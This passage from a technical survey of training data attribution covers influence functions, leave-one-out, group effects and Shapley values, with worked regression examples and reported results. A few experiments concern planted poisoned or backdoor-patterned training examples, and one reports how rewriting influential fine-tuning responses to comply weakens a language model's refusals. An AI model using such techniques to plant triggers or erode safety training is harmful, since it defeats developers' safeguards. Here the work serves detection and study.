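The last assumption fails when training magnifies small differences. Suppose we change an example's weight by ε, and let S be the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between the original and altered parameters is at most

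$$C\,\varepsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2AS}\big),$$

where C limits the change in the gradient and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. If A is 1, the bound is about 8Cε for S = 1 and 110,000Cε for S = 5. A bound is only a worst case, but the distance also grew exponentially in their experiments on BERT and ResNet. After a fast initial phase, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At a rate of 30, increasing S by just 0.1 makes the distance 20 times larger.

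Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long influence scores remain useful. From a saved checkpoint, they slightly lowered the weight of one training example and continued training with the same batches and random choices. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in test loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of reweighting an example over only a limited amount of further training.

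That conclusion is too broad for methods that follow the training run closely. MAGIC's high correlations show that a slope can remain accurate over much larger changes when researchers first make the training routine smooth.

### Correcting a prediction without retraining

Even if influence scores are accurate for only a few training steps, those steps may be enough to correct a mistake. Schioppa and colleagues tested this on a BERT film-review classifier and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the desired one, and fine-tuned the model on them for up to 50 steps. They also tried fine-tuning on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, without changing their labels.

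On the film reviews, both methods worked much better than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average, and training on the opposing examples, only 54 per cent of which had the desired label, didn't help.

The supporting examples mostly had correct labels already, so this procedure usually corrected one prediction by training the model on wrong labels for other examples. The experiment shows that, at least for BERT, the scores can find examples with an unusually strong influence on a prediction, but it doesn't show that errors in those examples caused the wrong prediction.

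### Training as a random draw

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* attributes much of the poor agreement to training noise. It also considers how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce, not just the average.

From this viewpoint, the most influential example can reasonably be defined in more than one way. Suppose ten training runs all predict 2 for some query. Without example A, all ten predict 3. Without example B, five predict 0 and five predict 4. Removing A moves the average by 1 and removing B leaves it unchanged, so A ranks higher by change in the average. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions. For two equally large sets of predictions, it is computed by sorting both sets, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square difference. The distance is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher by this measure.

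The paper illustrates this with a regression with one input variable. Removing training point 30 caused the largest shift in the average prediction at a chosen test input. Removing point 31 shifted the average only modestly, but it caused the largest Wasserstein distance because the predictions became much more uncertain. In a second test, on MNIST, influence functions predicted that removing certain training images would make training results less variable, and retraining confirmed this.

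### Influence functions without convexity

The same paper derives influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation. Once the parameters have settled near a minimum, the earlier recursion for the change Δ from removing z becomes, on average,

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H)\,\Delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{n}\nabla L(z).$$

The change Δ stops moving when the two contributions from each step cancel, which requires HΔ = ∇L(z)/n. If H is invertible, the solution is Δ = H⁻¹∇L(z)/n, the influence function. If some directions have no curvature, the limit also has a component along them, which depends on the history of the run.

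The proof covers runs of stochastic gradient descent that end at a local minimum. The loss can have many minima, so it need not be convex, but the proof needs six other assumptions:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The parameters and the estimated changes stay bounded during training.
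- At each minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- At the minima, curvatures that aren't zero stay above some fixed positive value.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly enough, along paths of limited length.

Ordinary training meets these conditions only roughly. Learning rates that add up to infinity require training to continue forever, and networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, are not smooth. But the limit was a good approximation in a small experiment with a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between unrolled and influence-function estimates reached about 90 per cent late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions had almost no effect on the predictions.

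A second derivation assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. In the limit where only the parameters with the lowest loss remain, adding the influence estimate to each trained model's parameters approximates the distribution that training without the example would produce. No other small, smooth shift gives a closer approximation, to second order in the change in the example's weight. The proof also assumes that all the parameters with the lowest loss fit the removed example equally well.

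These results justify the slope, but they don't justify extrapolating it to the removal of an example. In the two-parameter model, the influence function correctly gives the second example a slope of exactly zero, because training eventually reaches (1, 2) for any positive weight on that example. Training from scratch ends at (1, 0) only when the weight is zero.

### Rankings that change with the seed

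Even when the slope is accurate for each run, it can differ between runs. *f-INE* reports a test on MNIST with two training orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. One of those images got a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all selected noticeably different sets of influential examples when the data order changed.

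Averaging over seeds makes scores more stable, but it may hide differences that matter. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. The average effect is the same, but only the first removal reliably helps someone who trains a single model. For someone who trains 20 models and keeps the best, removing the second example gives an 88 per cent chance that at least one run gets the 1-point gain.

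The f-INE method scores an example by how easily its presence can be detected. During a single training run, it repeatedly compares the query's gradient with the gradients of batches that contain the example and batches that don't. It then looks for a threshold that separates the two sets of results. If α and β are the error rates on the two sets, the score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

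where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing at random gives error rates of 50 per cent and a score of 0, while error rates of 5 per cent give a score of 3.29. An argument similar to the central limit theorem shows that, over many similar training steps, a single number of this kind describes the whole trade-off between the two errors. The examples can then be put in one order, although the score measures an effect relative to the noise and not its absolute size.

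The researchers tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 examples slanted against Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of these examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Relative to their average, f-INE's scores also varied 64 per cent less across three random seeds. These tests measured stability and the ability to find planted examples, but not agreement with leave-one-out retraining.

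### Agreement with leave-one-out today

Comparing gradient estimates directly with retraining requires many seeds. *LoRIF* reports such a comparison for GPT-2 small, with a training set of 1,024 text sequences. The researchers chose 50 of these at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences. They then averaged the influence scores and the measured changes in loss over the seeds.

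Across 487 queries, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.36 for LoGRA (95 per cent interval 0.353 to 0.377) and 0.40 for LoRIF (0.385 to 0.408). The intervals do not overlap, so LoRIF's advantage is probably not due to which queries the test used. But they do not account for the choice of the 50 sequences, and another choice could change both correlations. The measured effects still contain some noise after averaging over 50 seeds, so LoRIF's correlation with the true average effects may be higher than 0.40.

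This correlation of 0.40 is much higher than the near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch that Bae and colleagues found, although the models, data and number of seeds all differ. It also avoids a weakness of the early tests, which mostly examined only the top-scoring examples. Still, the scores would put many pairs of examples in the wrong order. If the scores and true effects followed a joint normal distribution, about 63 per cent of pairs would be ordered correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

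### Removing the top and bottom of the ranking

The top and bottom of the ranking can be useful even when the order in between is unreliable. In a second experiment, the researchers used the full training set of 232,585 text blocks and ten queries. For each query, they removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked blocks and retrained the model with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the query's text better.

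| Blocks removed | Top, LoRIF | Top, LoGRA | Bottom, LoRIF | Bottom, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

All the average changes were in the predicted direction. Removing the top 128 blocks raised perplexity by about 0.007 per block, 30 times the per-block increase from removing the top 25 per cent, so the effect was concentrated near the top of the ranking.

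The models trained on less data also took fewer training steps, which alone would probably worsen their predictions. That may exaggerate the damage from removing the top blocks, but it makes the improvement from removing the bottom blocks more convincing. The differences between LoRIF and LoGRA were small. With only ten queries, LoRIF's advantage was statistically clear only at 25 per cent for the top blocks, but at 1 per cent and above for the bottom blocks.

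### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

The GPT-2 experiments measured how well a model predicted particular texts. Changing a broader behaviour by removing influential examples has proved harder. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC influence scores to choose the fine-tuning examples predicted to most strengthen or most weaken a language model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Each group made up 2.5 per cent of the data. They then deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses, and fine-tuned the model again with the same data order.

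Across four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The model declined to answer more often when the new responses did so, and less often when they gave an answer. These changes were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

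Luo and colleagues repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-7B, this time for refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's scores on three safety benchmarks, where higher is better. "Helpful" and "harmful" describe the predicted effect of the original training examples on refusal, not their content.

| Change to the examples | Examples chosen | HarmBench | WildGuard | WildJailbreak |
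|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.792 |
| Double the weight | Helpful | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.779 |
| Double the weight | Harmful | 0.863 | 0.935 | 0.784 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.853 | 0.935 | 0.793 |
| Delete | Helpful | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.784 |
| Delete | Harmful | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.784 |
| Delete | Random | 0.806 | 0.921 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Helpful | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.880 |
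| Rewrite to refuse | Harmful | 0.838 | 0.947 | 0.831 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Random | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | Helpful | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.334 |
| Rewrite to comply | Harmful | 0.584 | 0.657 | 0.471 |
| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.346 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples lowered the HarmBench score, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones raised it. Deleting random examples had a larger effect than deleting either selected group, so the differences between the deletion results are probably mostly noise.

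Rewriting examples gives the model new information, so we should expect it to have a larger effect than deleting them, whichever examples are chosen. Comparing with random examples is therefore a better test of the influence scores. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply did much more damage than rewriting random ones on HarmBench and WildGuard, but almost the same damage on WildJailbreak.

Part of the explanation is that the influence scores identified prompts related to the behaviour, even when the original responses did not display it. In the tests with unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues also selected the examples that the model's internal activations most strongly marked as unanswerable. Rewriting the responses in these examples to decline had little effect, probably because many already declined. More of the examples selected by influence score had responses that could still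 be changed to decline. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, those of the supposedly harmful examples changed sign, from harmful to helpful.

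## Duplicates and groups: when the values of single examples do not add up

Deleting training examples may change a model very little if similar examples remain in the data. Suppose a dataset contains two exact copies of an example, and the model's accuracy is 0.5 with neither copy and 0.8 with one or both. Removing either copy alone leaves accuracy at 0.8, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0, the same as a useless record. Removing both lowers accuracy by 0.3.

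The Shapley value gives each copy 0.15. If the copies join the dataset in random order, whichever comes first adds 0.3 and the other adds nothing, and each comes first half the time.

Zero is the correct leave-one-out value here, because leave-one-out measures what would happen if only this one record were missing. Someone handling a request to delete a single record may want to know exactly that. But the two zeros can't be used together to predict the effect of removing both copies, because each assumes that the other copy stays. A data buyer who dropped every record with a value of zero would drop both copies and lose 0.3.

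The sum can also be too large. Suppose one record contains a question and another its answer, and accuracy reaches 0.8 only when the model is trained on both. Removing either record lowers accuracy by 0.3, so their values sum to 0.6, which is more than the drop from removing both.

| Pair of examples | Leave-one-out value of each | Sum of the two | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
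|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Question and answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values add up to the right total for both pairs. But they are the same for both, so we can't tell from them whether deleting one record is harmless or lowers the total by 0.3.

### How one outlier hides another

The same thing happens in the regression through the origin with the points (1, 1), (1, 1.2), (1, 0.8) and (4, 4.4) if we add a second copy of (4, 4.4). The sum of x² becomes 35 and the sum of xy becomes 38.2, so the slope is 1.0914.

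| Removed | New slope | Exact change | Sum of exact single changes | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of (4, 4.4) | 1.0842 | −0.0072 | −0.0072 | −0.0039 |
| Both copies | 1.0000 | −0.0914 | −0.0144 | −0.0078 |

When the dataset had only one copy of (4, 4.4), removing it changed the slope by −0.0842. With two copies, removing one changes the slope by only −0.0072, because the other keeps the line almost where it was. Statisticians call this masking, since one outlier hides the effect of another. The leverage correction makes the estimate for removing one copy exact, but the two corrected estimates add up to less than a sixth of the actual change from removing both.

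In their study of influential subsets, Hu and colleagues derive the size of the gap for any number of copies in a linear regression. If each of c copies has leverage h, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Here h is 16/35, so removing both copies has 12.7 times the effect of removing one. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, when the copies supply nearly all the information in their direction and the other examples do little to constrain the fit there.

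Single effects can also fail to add up when the points are not identical. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a pair at (λ, λ) and (λ, λ + c), the sum of the two exact single effects tends to zero as λ grows, while the joint effect generally does not. If we move both copies in our example to (40, 44), the single effects on the slope add up to −0.0002, but removing both copies changes the slope by −0.0999. With the exact leave-one-out formula, we correctly identified a lone outlier earlier, but we would miss this pair.

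They also built a more realistic case, with 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and a cluster of 10 points far to the right. The cluster also slopes downwards, but it sits high enough to give the whole dataset a slope of +0.52. Without those 10 points, 1 per cent of the data, the slope is −0.99. Selecting points by influence scores or by exact leave-one-out values gave a mixture from the two groups, and the slope stayed positive after their removal. An analyst relying on either method would have concluded that removing 1 per cent of the data could not reverse the result.

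### Why the scores add up and the effects do not

Influence estimates are additive because they multiply every example's gradient by the same inverse Hessian. Actually removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian, and the effect of that depends on which other examples are removed with it.

For least squares, the exact change from removing a set S is

$$\theta_{-S} - \theta = -N^{-1}X_S^{\top}\,(I - M_S)^{-1}\,e_S, \qquad M_S = X_S N^{-1} X_S^{\top},$$

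where the rows of X_S are the features of the removed examples, e_S lists their residuals, and N is the sum of xxᵀ over the full training set. The diagonal of M_S contains the leverages. The other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how far the prediction for one example moves when the label of another changes. As Hu and colleagues point out, the inverse in the middle can be written as a series, I + M_S + M_S² + …, and keeping only I gives the sum of the influence estimates. Keeping only the diagonal of M_S gives the sum of the exact single effects. Both shortcuts drop the cross-leverages.

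For the two copies of (4, 4.4), all four entries of M_S are 16/35, and each term of the series is 32/35 times the previous one. The first term is −0.0078, and the first two sum to −0.0150. It takes 26 terms to reach 90 per cent of the true change, so a second-order correction would barely help.

The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins is also additive and would give −0.0144 for the pair. Their accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples have small cross-leverages, meaning that they barely overlap. Exact copies with high leverage violate this assumption.

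Effects on the query's loss can fail to add up even when the parameter changes do, because the loss is curved. In the delivery example, where the model predicts 20 minutes for a query that took 19, the leave-one-out values of the 8-minute and 44-minute deliveries add up to 15 + 24 = 39. But removing the first raises the prediction and removing the second lowers it. Without both, the prediction is 16 and the loss rises from 1 to 9, so the pair's value is only 8, less than that of either delivery alone.

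### Early tests on large groups

Most early tests of influence functions removed one example at a time. Koh and colleagues suspected that the effect of removing large groups of similar examples would be much harder to estimate, for the reasons above, and tried to make the estimates fail. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some came from clusters of similar features or gradients, some contained the examples with the most positive or negative influence on a query, and others were random. They then retrained a logistic regression without each group.

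The estimates were too small but ranked the groups almost correctly. The wide range of group sizes may have helped, since any method will usually assign a larger effect to a group a hundred times larger. Groups that arose naturally gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

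Koh and colleagues also showed that influence estimates do not always rank groups correctly. For c copies of one example in a logistic regression, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − ch, where h is the same generalised leverage as before. This divisor can be close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for another, and they constructed data in which it scrambled the ranking. In another dataset they constructed, some groups had influence estimates and Newton steps with opposite signs. The high correlations therefore describe the datasets and groups tested, and anyone searching for the most damaging group is deliberately looking for exceptions.

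### Searching for the most influential set

Suppose we want to find the k examples whose joint removal changes the model most. Trying every set is infeasible. Huang and colleagues calculate that, at one second per analysis, checking every set of 16 households in a study of 16,500 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years. The usual shortcut is to score each example once and take the top k. Economists use this shortcut to test whether a published result depends on a few observations. In one large trial of microcredit, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

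Picking the k examples with the largest individual effects works if effects are additive. In the regression with two copies of (4, 4.4), suppose we want the two points whose removal moves the slope furthest in either direction. The point (1, 0.8) has the largest single effect, at +0.0086, followed by the copies at −0.0072 each. The top two are therefore (1, 0.8) and one copy, and removing them changes the slope by 0.0086. Removing both copies changes it by more than ten times as much.

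Hu and colleagues call this kind of failure amplification and identify a second kind, cancellation, in which two examples each have a large effect in the desired direction, yet removing both has less effect than removing only one. This can happen because, once the first is removed, the refitted model may pass on the other side of the second example, which then pulls the fit in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues prove that both failures can occur in linear regression even when the effect of removing each example alone is computed exactly. A single non-zero cross-leverage is enough for cancellation to occur.

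An adaptive search refits the model and recalculates the scores after each removal. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair under cancellation if the example with the largest single effect belongs to that pair. In their experiments with a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, the adaptive search found sets with larger average effects than top-k selection did at every size they tried.

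It can still miss duplicates because it never reverses a choice. In our regression, it first removes (1, 0.8). The line then passes exactly through (4, 4.4), so removing one copy of that point has no effect. It next removes one of the remaining points at x = 1 and ends with a change of about 0.012. But if we only want to lower the slope, it correctly removes both copies, the first for a change of −0.0072 and the second for a further −0.0842.

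That may explain why the adaptive search did so well when Huang and colleagues tested whether removing a small share of the data could reverse the sign of a slope. The search found all 10 points in the misleading cluster, and the researchers could not construct a realistic dataset on which the version with exact single effects failed. Removing k points takes k rounds of refitting and scoring, which is quick for least squares but rarely practical for a large neural network.

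### A correction for the query's loss

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* offers a cheaper repair. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), where H is the Hessian of the average training loss, so that uᵢ/n is the usual estimate of the parameter change from removing example i. Let u_S be the sum of these vectors over a group. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* sets out, the estimated rise in the query's loss f is

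$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,$$

where H_f is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence estimates. The second contains a product for every pair of examples in the group. Where the query's loss curves upwards, this product is positive if the two removals move the model in similar directions and negative if they move it in opposite directions.

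The estimated change in the prediction is +2.4 minutes for the 8-minute delivery and −4.8 minutes for the 44-minute delivery, which sum to −2.4. The ordinary estimate of the pair's value is −4.8, which has the wrong sign. The correction adds 5.76, for a total of +0.96. This is still well short of the true value of +8, because the prediction falls by 4 minutes, not the estimated 2.4.

The correction therefore accounts for only one of the two causes of non-additivity, the curvature of the query's loss. It still adds up the parameter changes. For the slope in our regression, H_f is zero, so the estimate for the two copies stays at −0.0078. A second-order correction from 2020, by Samyadeep Basu, Xuchen You and Soheil Feizi, addresses the parameter changes instead, but it was unstable in the 2026 tests.

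Those tests covered six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9. They used groups of similar examples, for which summing scores works badly. In all six, the new estimates had the highest Spearman correlation with retraining, up to 0.67 above that of the ordinary sum.

The same formula can help choose which examples to add to a dataset. Adding a group reverses the sign of the first term but not the second, so the second becomes a penalty for choosing examples that have overlapping effects. In logistic regression, the interaction between two examples is the product of their prediction errors and a measure of how similar their features are. Similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

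In the largest test, each method chose 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 instruction-following examples, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and AQuA (algebra questions), and the average score over seven tasks.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
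| Highest single influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| Similar text, RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 61.1 |
| Similar text, NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 61.8 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

The second and last rows differ only in the interaction term, so that term accounts for the 9.5-point difference in the average. Without it, choosing the most influential examples did worse than choosing at random. In smaller tests on images, the same rule filled small selections with examples from only a few classes. On GSM8K, picking text that resembled the target problems worked best.

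### A correction for the group's own curvature

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, correct the other part of the estimate, the parameter change. They begin by observing that a sum near zero can describe a group whose members all have little influence or one whose members have large, opposing influences. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the group into clusters of examples with similar gradients.
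2. Calculate each cluster's contribution to the estimated parameter change, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. With a weight of 1 on each, these add up to the ordinary estimate.
3. Choose new weights α₁, α₂ and so on, so that the combined change δ = α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,g_S^{\top}\delta \;-\; \frac{1}{2n}\,\delta^{\top}C_S\,\delta.$$

Here G is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, g_S is the sum of the group's gradients, and C_S is the group's contribution to the curvature, before averaging. Without the last term, the best weights would all be 1. That term removes the group's curvature, as a Newton step does, but the method only has to solve for a few weights instead of inverting a new matrix.

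The two copies of (4, 4.4) need this correction. They form one cluster and account for 32/35 of the curvature, so with no damping the best weight is 35/3. Multiplying −0.0078 by 35/3 gives the exact change of −0.0914. One weight is enough here because the model has only one parameter, but in larger models different parts of a group may need different weights.

Choi and colleagues removed random groups and measured prediction accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect. For a logistic regression on the DogFish images with 30 per cent of the data removed, using two clusters instead of one raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945. For ResNet-9 with 1 per cent removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. On MNIST, one cluster already reached 0.993. Clustering by ordinary distance between gradients worked about as well as a version that accounted for curvature, and in one timing test it reduced clustering time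 from 59 seconds to 0.3 seconds.

These tests compared the method with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining, so a high R² does not mean that the method predicts what a retrained network would do. Random groups are also an easy case, because they contain few near-copies.

The researchers also propose treating high variation among the members' individual scores as a warning sign that their sum is unreliable. In random groups, more variation went with larger errors. But exact copies have identical scores, so a group of duplicates would pass this check even though its sum can be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

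### Scoring a set by its information

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, drop the additive score altogether. They treat the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values and put a probability distribution over its predictions. The score of a set is the increase in uncertainty about the query when the set is missing:

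$$\text{information loss}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{variance of the prediction without } S}{\text{variance of the prediction with all the data}}.$$

In our regression, if the noise and the prior for the slope both have variance 1, the variance of a prediction is proportional to 1/(1 + Σx²). With all five points, 1 + Σx² is 36. It falls to 20 without one copy of (4, 4.4) and to 4 without both. The information loss is ½ log(36/20) = 0.29 for one copy and ½ log(36/4) = 1.10 for both, almost four times as much, so the score reflects that each copy partly makes up for the loss of the other.

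Information gain, by contrast, measures how much a set reduces uncertainty when the model has no other data. One copy scores 1.42 and two score 1.75, so the second adds only 0.33. Because of such diminishing returns, picking examples one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible information gain for a set of that size. Information loss has no such guarantee, but it is closer to leaving a set out.

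These scores depend on the labels only through the trained network. A correctly labelled point and a mislabelled one with the same features reduce the variance equally, so an example with a high score can be helpful or harmful.

Tailor and colleagues tested how well each method could choose a small training set from CIFAR-10. With 500 images, 1 per cent of the data, a network trained on the set with the highest information gain reached 35.3 per cent accuracy. Random images gave 30.8 per cent, EK-FAC influence scores 23.2 and TRAK 15.7. Much of the gap came from unbalanced classes. The other methods improved considerably when forced to pick equally from every class, but still did worse than information gain. Information loss did poorly on this task, as we might expect of a score designed for removals.

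It did much better at finding planted examples. The researchers added small patterns to 50 training images in each class and changed their labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. For a query with the pattern, the 50 images with the highest information loss were the 50 planted ones in essentially every test. EK-FAC found only about 6 per cent of them. A simple comparison of the network's internal features found 98.5 per cent, so most of this success did not need a score for sets. Another test removed high-scoring images, retrained the network, and checked whether it then misclassified the query. In this test, TRAK came close to the new methods on CIFAR-10, and EK-FAC was better for small removals on a text task with BERT.

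### Leave-one-out compared with Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by considering every subset, including those in which an example's copies are missing. Jia and colleagues compare it with leave-one-out using a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which both have simple formulas. The classifier finds the K training examples most similar to the query, and its utility is the share of them with the correct label. Number the examples from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. If example i is among the K nearest, removing it lets in example K + 1, so its leave-one-out value is

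$$v_i = \frac{c_i - c_{K+1}}{K}.$$

Every other example has a value of zero. The Shapley values start from the farthest example, with φₙ = cₙ/n, and work inwards:

$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K, i)}{i}.$$

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1 has three training examples. The two nearest to the test point are correctly labelled copies of each other, and the third has the wrong label. All three leave-one-out values are zero, although the classifier would be wrong without both copies. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each copy and 0 for the third example.

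Jia and colleagues then ask whether the more valuable of two examples also adds more, on average, to a random set of other data. They prove that, under a mild condition, Shapley values always give the right order, whereas leave-one-out values do so only when both examples are among the K nearest neighbours. This criterion favours the Shapley value because that value is itself an average contribution to random sets. The criterion suits a buyer who doesn't yet know what other data the model will use, but not someone who wants to know the effect of deleting an example from a fixed dataset.

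Their second result concerns differentially private training, which restricts the effect of any single example. As the dataset grows, the upper limit on leave-one-out values shrinks faster than the limit on Shapley values, because the Shapley value includes small subsets, where one example can matter more. Shapley values may therefore separate good examples from bad ones more clearly, but upper limits alone don't prove it.

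In practice, Shapley values did better than leave-one-out values on tasks such as finding wrong labels and choosing data. In one test, Jia and colleagues valued the handwritten digits in one collection by how much they helped classify digits in another, then kept only those with positive values. Accuracy on the second collection rose from 31.7 per cent to 44.9 per cent with sampled Shapley values and to 47.0 per cent with nearest-neighbour Shapley values, but fell to 29.4 per cent with leave-one-out values.

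The sampled values come from adding examples in random orders and retraining as the set grows. Jia and colleagues could do this in a reasonable time for about 1,000 examples with simple models, but not for larger datasets and deep networks. The nearest-neighbour formula needs no retraining and takes little more computation than sorting the examples by distance. Its values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but only a proxy for the examples' values for the network being explained.

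Wang and Jia's tests with different seeds showed that averaging over subsets does not remove the noise from training either. The values still depend on how many copies of an example the dataset contains. With a third copy of the vital example, each copy's Shapley value falls from 0.15 to 0.10, so a participant who submits the example twice gets 0.20 while one who submits it once gets 0.10.

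## Which examples gradient scores rank highest, and why

People who use gradient scores to explain an output usually read only the first few examples in the ranking, and those can look unrelated to the output. *LoRIF* reports a case from the language model OLMo-3-7B in which the query was a group theory problem and LoGRA's top-ranked training example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password.

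Irrelevant top-ranked examples were common. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated the top example each method chose for 1,000 queries. It rated LoGRA's choice completely irrelevant for 31.7 per cent of the queries on OLMo-3-7B and 41.3 per cent on Apertus-70B, compared with 17.8 and 16.0 per cent for LoRIF. LoRIF's projections were 64 times as large, so many of LoGRA's strange choices probably came from approximation error. But some surprising examples rank highly because the influence formula gives higher scores to examples with large gradients.

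### Large gradients

Ignoring curvature, an influence score is the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for the whole ranking, so an example's position depends on the length of its own gradient times the cosine. Suppose a closely related example has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, while an outlier has a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.05. The products are 0.8 and 1.0, so the outlier ranks higher even though its gradient is almost perpendicular to the query's. A cosine this small can arise by chance, so the outlier can rank near the top for many unrelated queries and near the bottom for others where the cosine is negative.

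Wrong labels produce large gradients because the model predicts a different label. In logistic regression, the gradient is (p − y)x. If a model gives a spam email a 95 per cent chance of being spam, the size of p − y is 0.05 with the correct label and 0.95 with the wrong one, so the wrong label makes the gradient 19 times as large. Unusual examples also tend to have large gradients, unless the model adjusts to fit them, as the regression line did with the distant point at (40, 44).

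The length of a text example also affects its score. If the loss is a sum over tokens, every token adds to the gradient, so a long document can have a large one. If the loss is an average, a relevant word contributes less to the gradient in a long document than in a short one.

*RelatIF* (2020) reported that influence functions tended to select atypical or misclassified examples unrelated to the query. Its own measure, relative influence, selected examples more specific to the query. The paper does not call either list better in general, since someone who suspects spurious examples in a dataset may want to see both. Pruthi and colleagues used the same tendency to select atypical or misclassified examples when they found wrong labels by scoring each image against itself.

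### Scaling every gradient to the same length

TrackStar removes this bias by scaling each gradient to length 1. In the example above, again ignoring curvature, the outlier's score falls to 0.05, while the related example's score stays at 0.8.

But the scaled scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example. The delivery model has only one parameter, so its gradients can point in only two directions. For the 19-minute query, the 8-, 12- and 16-minute deliveries all score +1 and the 44-minute delivery scores −1, even though removing the 8-minute delivery moves the prediction three times as far as removing the 16-minute one. The 20-minute delivery has a gradient of zero, so it has no score. Gradients in larger models can point in more directions, but the scaling still discards the size of each effect, so the scores cannot be added up to predict what removing a group would do.

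Scaling can also rank the wrong texts highest. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all their gradients this way and looked at the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences for queries about facts. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these mentioned a correct name. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

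### Examples the model has already learned

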